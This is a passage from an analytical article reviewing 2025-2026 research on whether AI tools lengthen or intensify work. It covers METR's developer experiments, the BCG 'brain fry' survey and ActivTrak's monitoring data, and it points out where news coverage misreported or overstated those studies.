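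The 19% figure is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, those ten took about 18% less time per task and the newcomers about 4% less, although the range of uncertainty for each estimate includes no effect. METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

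In April, Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people might be presenting this as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are again people's own estimates, but together with the second experiment they make it likely that AI now speeds up many programmers. A journalist who cites the slowdown today is describing the tools of early 2025.

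METR's difficulties also lend some support to the Berkeley study. Some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Ranganathan and Ye had described the same kind of multitasking, which METR found without looking for it.

TechCrunch also compared the Berkeley study with a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organization that circulates economists' research. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found average time savings of 3%, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and no meaningful change in hours or earnings.

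This paper is closer to the Berkeley question because it includes working hours, and it gives little support to the idea that AI lengthens the working week. But official records would miss a prompt typed at lunch, and they can't show whether each hour has become more intense. The Danish workers also answered the survey in 2023 and 2024, when most people who used AI at work used chatbots and few had agents.

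A more recent survey suggests that an average like 3% hides large differences between workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. They found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 33% used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the time saved. The keen users at the Berkeley company may have resembled that 9%. But saving time on old tasks doesn't mean that workers had less to do overall.

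Futurism had also cited two more pieces of research from 2025. One was an MIT report known for the claim that about 95% of companies had seen no measurable return from generative AI. That result is about financial returns, not workload, and more recent evidence on productivity is mixed. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs analysis from March 2026 that found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but gains in customer service and software development.

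The other was a survey on "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but that a colleague has to repair. About 40% of the 1,150 US office workers surveyed had received some in the previous month. The engineers at the company in the Berkeley study had much the same problem, but the survey covered only this source of extra work, so it can't show whether people's total workload had grown.

### “AI brain fry”

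In early March *Harvard Business Review* published another article about the strain of working with AI, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). It describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The researchers were from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on matters including AI, and worked with the University of California, Riverside. According to Search Engine Journal, they ran the survey in January 2026, and 41% of the respondents were leaders of some kind.

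The researchers defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced it. The researchers asked whether respondents had *ever* felt this way, so a single occurrence would count. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI or something else had tired them out.

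The share varied widely by job. ITPro gives 26% for marketing, 19% for human resources, 18% for software development and 16% for IT, but only about 9% for management and leadership. If managers rarely experience the problem themselves, they may be slow to notice it in their staff.

Supervising AI seemed to be the most tiring part. People whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg gave the example of reading and interpreting AI-written text, as opposed to letting an agent handle administrative tasks. Respondents felt more productive with up to three AI tools, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others.

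A survey taken at one moment can't show what caused these differences. People with four AI tools may have harder or more chaotic jobs, and people who already want to leave may be more likely to say that the tools are exhausting. BCG nevertheless wrote in its notice that brain fry “can increase” errors and the intention to quit.

Some uses of AI were associated with less strain. BCG says AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks and frees time for creative ones. *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload*, a George Mason University column by one of its deans, adds that workers who used AI this way often reported less burnout and more engagement. Brain fry was also less common where managers provided training and support. Bedard, the BCG partner who led much of the publicity, called the findings an early warning and not a reason to stop using AI.

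The survey found something close to the Berkeley study's task expansion among workers at many companies. According to the George Mason column, many respondents felt responsible for producing more work and monitoring more output in the same amount of time. But the researchers told Axios that brain fry differs from burnout, which is chronic. A finance director in the survey described becoming unable to think about a piece of work and having to return to it the next day, whereas burnout does not clear up overnight.

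Several reports blurred this distinction or merged the two projects. Rogelberg's story in *Fortune*, which had also overstated the Berkeley findings on burnout, said the Berkeley researchers had suggested an “antidote to AI brain fry”, which was to confine AI tasks to a specific block of the day. Ranganathan and Ye had published their article about a month before the survey came out, and it does not mention brain fry. They had proposed batching notifications, not limiting AI use to part of the day. An employee who followed Rogelberg's version might spend three hours supervising AI without a break, which the survey suggests would be particularly tiring.

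Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* presents the brain fry survey as the latest example of a “grim trend” and the share of AI users affected, 14%, as alarming. The question was whether they had ever experienced it, and the other 86% did not say yes. The evidence for the trend was also less varied than a reader might suppose. Gabriella Kellerman worked on both the survey and the workslop research, and the results of both appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, as did the Berkeley article.

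### Computer records from 164,000 workers

ActivTrak sells software that lets employers monitor what their staff do on computers, so its research uses logs of that activity, whereas Ranganathan and Ye used notes and interviews. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), published on 11 March, covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations over three years. The company compared people's activity in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145% and on business-management software by 94%. Focused time fell by 9%, or 23 minutes a day, among AI users and hardly changed among non-users.

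ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison covered only 10,584 people at 376 companies, about 6% of the total of 164,000, according to a footnote. Landymore, in *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, and Newport, in *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, both applied the comparison to all 164,000, and Newport singled out the method for praise. Small (2026) gave the same impression in *Entrepreneur*. All three drew on a story in *The Wall Street Journal*, so the error may have started there, though each writer could have made it while shortening the text. Burleigh (2026) gave the right number in *Fortune* on 13 March, in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*.

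The increases ActivTrak reports for a large sample of 10,584 people are hard to fit into a working day. Time rose by at least 27% in every category it measured, while the average workday across all the employees it tracked became 2% shorter, at 8 hours 44 minutes. The two figures cover different groups, but people can't spend a quarter more time on everything unless their days get much longer or a lot of their time went unrecorded before. Some of the rise may come from people who had hardly used a program, since going from two minutes of chat a day to five is an increase of 150%. Others may have taken up AI when they started a busy project. ActivTrak's announcement doesn't rule this out, because it compares AI users with non-users on focused time but not on email or chat.

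The records measure something related to work intensification, because more messages and less concentration would make a day feel denser. But they can't show whether a designer had started writing code, or whether someone spent an hour in a chat program discussing a difficult decision or gossiping.

Ranganathan commented on ActivTrak's results for *The Wall Street Journal*, so reporters had some reason to put the two studies together. Landymore quotes her as saying that workers often put the time they save into more work because AI makes extra tasks feel easy. She said only that this “can lead to cognitive overload, burnout” and worse decisions, a caution that much of the coverage had dropped. Landymore called her study ongoing and said that employees had used AI voluntarily, but the article's headline was about AI “forcing” people to work harder.

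ActivTrak also published figures that fit the gloomy story much less well. Over the period, the share of employees with healthy work patterns rose from 66% to 75%, and burnout risk fell by 22%, to 5% of employees. AI users had 9% more days in the healthy range than non-users. IT Brief New Zealand included that last figure, but Burleigh, Landymore and Newport left out all three. But weekend work grew by more than 40%, and the risk of disengagement rose from 19% to 23%. ActivTrak presumably infers burnout risk from patterns of computer use rather than by asking people how they feel, so its 5% isn't comparable with the 83% in the DHR Global survey.

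ActivTrak, a monitoring company, has an obvious interest in telling employers that AI changes work in ways they can't see. It said in its announcement that most companies lack reliable data on these changes, and it sells that kind of data. Its website also lists the March coverage, including *Fortune*'s headline about strained workloads. A commenter on Newport's blog also objected to the company's interest and called the report weak support for Newport's argument. Another commenter, a software developer, said tasks that once took a week now took an hour, but he worked roughly the same hours because his employer expected it.

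Less than two weeks after Burleigh's story, *Fortune* ran one with nearly the opposite message. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) described workers running errands and exercising in the middle of the day. Its source was a survey of more than 1,000 office workers for Zoom, in which 76% of AI users said they saved at least half an hour a day. Zoom sells AI tools and, as Burleigh had reported, its chief executive predicts a working week of three or four days. OpenAI, which had an even more direct interest in the result, surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and found savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025).

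These surveys don't necessarily contradict ActivTrak, whose spokeswoman, Gabriela Mauch, accepted that AI frees up capacity. She said the time immediately went into other work, while Zoom's respondents said they used it to take breaks. Both could be true of different people, and employees who go to a gym class in the afternoon may not want to tell a company that monitors computers.

### Summer and autumn

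By the middle of the year ActivTrak was reporting more positive findings. Altemus (2026), in *Moving Beyond the Hype*, analysed 120,620 users at 1,009 organizations from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The deepest users of AI, 2% of the total, averaged a workday span of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for moderate users. Altemus called this the “exact opposite” of a treadmill of overwork. ActivTrak's chief executive wrote about the same workers in Fortune in August, in *What 120,620 workers reveal about AI maturity* (2026).

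A gap of 19 minutes between two groups of AI users is weak evidence for that conclusion. Altemus gives no workday span for people without AI, and AI users as a whole had 17 minutes more productive time a day than non-users. About 69% of the deepest users had a healthy workload, roughly the same share as non-users, while moderate users had the highest share, at 75%.

In Sweden, the business site Dagens PS was still presenting the Berkeley research as new on 1 August, almost six months after it came out. In *AI skulle spara tid* (“AI was supposed to save time”), Jacobs (2026) makes clear that the research took place at one technology company, but leaves out that it was unfinished and that nobody had to use AI. He repeats the early mistake that the researchers followed around 200 employees. He also attributes to them a warning that companies could become “factories for burnout”, a phrase close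 to “burnout machines”, which was TechCrunch's wording and not the researchers'.

Jacobs drew partly on the Norwegian site Nettavisen, so the study had also reached Norway. He cites a Norwegian developer, Anine Aarvold Harto, who said that when a two-day task takes two hours, her employer expects her to produce more. She describes the loss of saved time more clearly than anyone in the Berkeley article, but like the Hacker News commenter TechCrunch quoted, she is describing pressure from an employer.

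By October other companies were reaching similar conclusions without mentioning Berkeley. Tilo (2026), in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*, reported that Jabra, which makes headsets and meeting equipment, had surveyed more than 6,000 office workers. Of these, 85% said they did more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, and 35% said some part of their work had shrunk. At least a fifth must therefore have said both, and they did not necessarily have more to do overall, since someone who swapped paperwork for planning would also have said both. The respondents described changes over a year, and Jabra attributed those changes to AI.

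More people in Jabra's survey said AI had strengthened their connection with colleagues (39%) than said it had weakened it (14%), and only about 6% reported loneliness. Ranganathan and Ye had recommended protected time for conversation because they worried that AI would leave people working alone. Jabra's figures suggest this is less of a problem than they feared, though the company sells meeting equipment and so has a commercial interest in finding that people are meeting more.

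### Ninety minutes longer

On 29 October the monitoring company ActivTrak returned to the subject of overwork with *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which compared 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September. The average workday span was 7.6 hours for non-users and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for different groups of AI users. The gap therefore ranged from 48 to 90 minutes, depending on the group, and the headlines used the 90-minute figure.

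A workday span normally runs from the first recorded activity to the last, including any gaps. Suppose one employee works from nine to five with an hour for lunch. Her span is eight hours, and she works seven of them. Her colleague works from eight to three, also with an hour for lunch, collects his children, and checks an AI agent's results from 5:50 to six o'clock. His span is ten hours, but he works 50 minutes less than she does.

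The span is therefore a poor measure of hours worked, but quite a good measure of whether people “extended work into more hours of the day”, as Ranganathan and Ye reported. On this narrow point, ActivTrak's data match the Berkeley study better than most of the research that reporters cited alongside it.

However, the research compared AI users with other people, and the users may have had longer days before they started using AI. Programmers and ambitious managers probably use AI more than average. Non-users may include part-timers and people who spend much of the day on the phone or with customers, where monitoring software records little. Following the same people as they took up AI, as ActivTrak had done in March, would address some of these problems. Mauch nevertheless made a causal claim, saying that the research “shows it contributes to longer workdays”.

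The heaviest AI users may not have had the longest days. ActivTrak defined them as people who used AI for more than 45 minutes a day over at least five sessions. They did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, and this work took up 32.3% of their workday, compared with 31.9% for non-users. If these are percentages of the span, the heavy users' average span would be about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range, and lighter users would have had the 9.1-hour days. That would agree with Altemus, who found shorter days among the deepest users than among moderate ones, and it would count against the argument that more AI use means a longer day.

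| Analysis | People | Comparison | Length of workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, March | 163,638 | All employees over time | Fell 2%, to 8h 44m |
| Altemus, mid-2026 | 120,620 | Deepest and moderate AI users | 6h 46m and 7h 5m |
| ActivTrak, October | 9,140 | AI users and non-users | 8.4 to 9.1 hours and 7.6 hours |

The last two analyses overlap from April to June 2026, yet both of Altemus's groups of AI users have shorter spans than the October non-users. The company must have chosen its workers or calculated the span differently, so the figures can't be combined to show a trend.

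News reports varied in how carefully they handled the October analysis. In Gizmodo, Gil (2026) wrote in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* that people with long hours might simply be more likely to adopt AI. He then described the Berkeley research as a separate study of one company with 200 employees, which found that people often did more without being asked. He did not mention that the Berkeley research was in progress. It had been labelled that way nine months earlier, and no full paper had appeared since.

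The next day Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) explained that spans are not necessarily hours of active work and that the analysis did not establish a cause. These are the two most important caveats, and few other reports included both. The article also introduced the Berkeley study cautiously, as research suggesting that AI “could” expand people's responsibilities. But its headline described AI users as “working up to 90 minutes longer a day”, and the line beneath described the Berkeley workers as “extending their working hours”, although Ranganathan and Ye had published no total for hours.

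By 8 November the caveats about ActivTrak's figures had gone. In *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, Wilkins (2026) wrote in Futurism that AI users put in up to 90 minutes more work, and called the span an “active workday”. He also attributed the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users, and said that workers forced to adopt AI were becoming less efficient over time, although ActivTrak had not measured their output. But by calling ActivTrak a “workplace surveillance company”, he gave readers a better idea of where the numbers came from than Gil did with “workplace productivity software company”.
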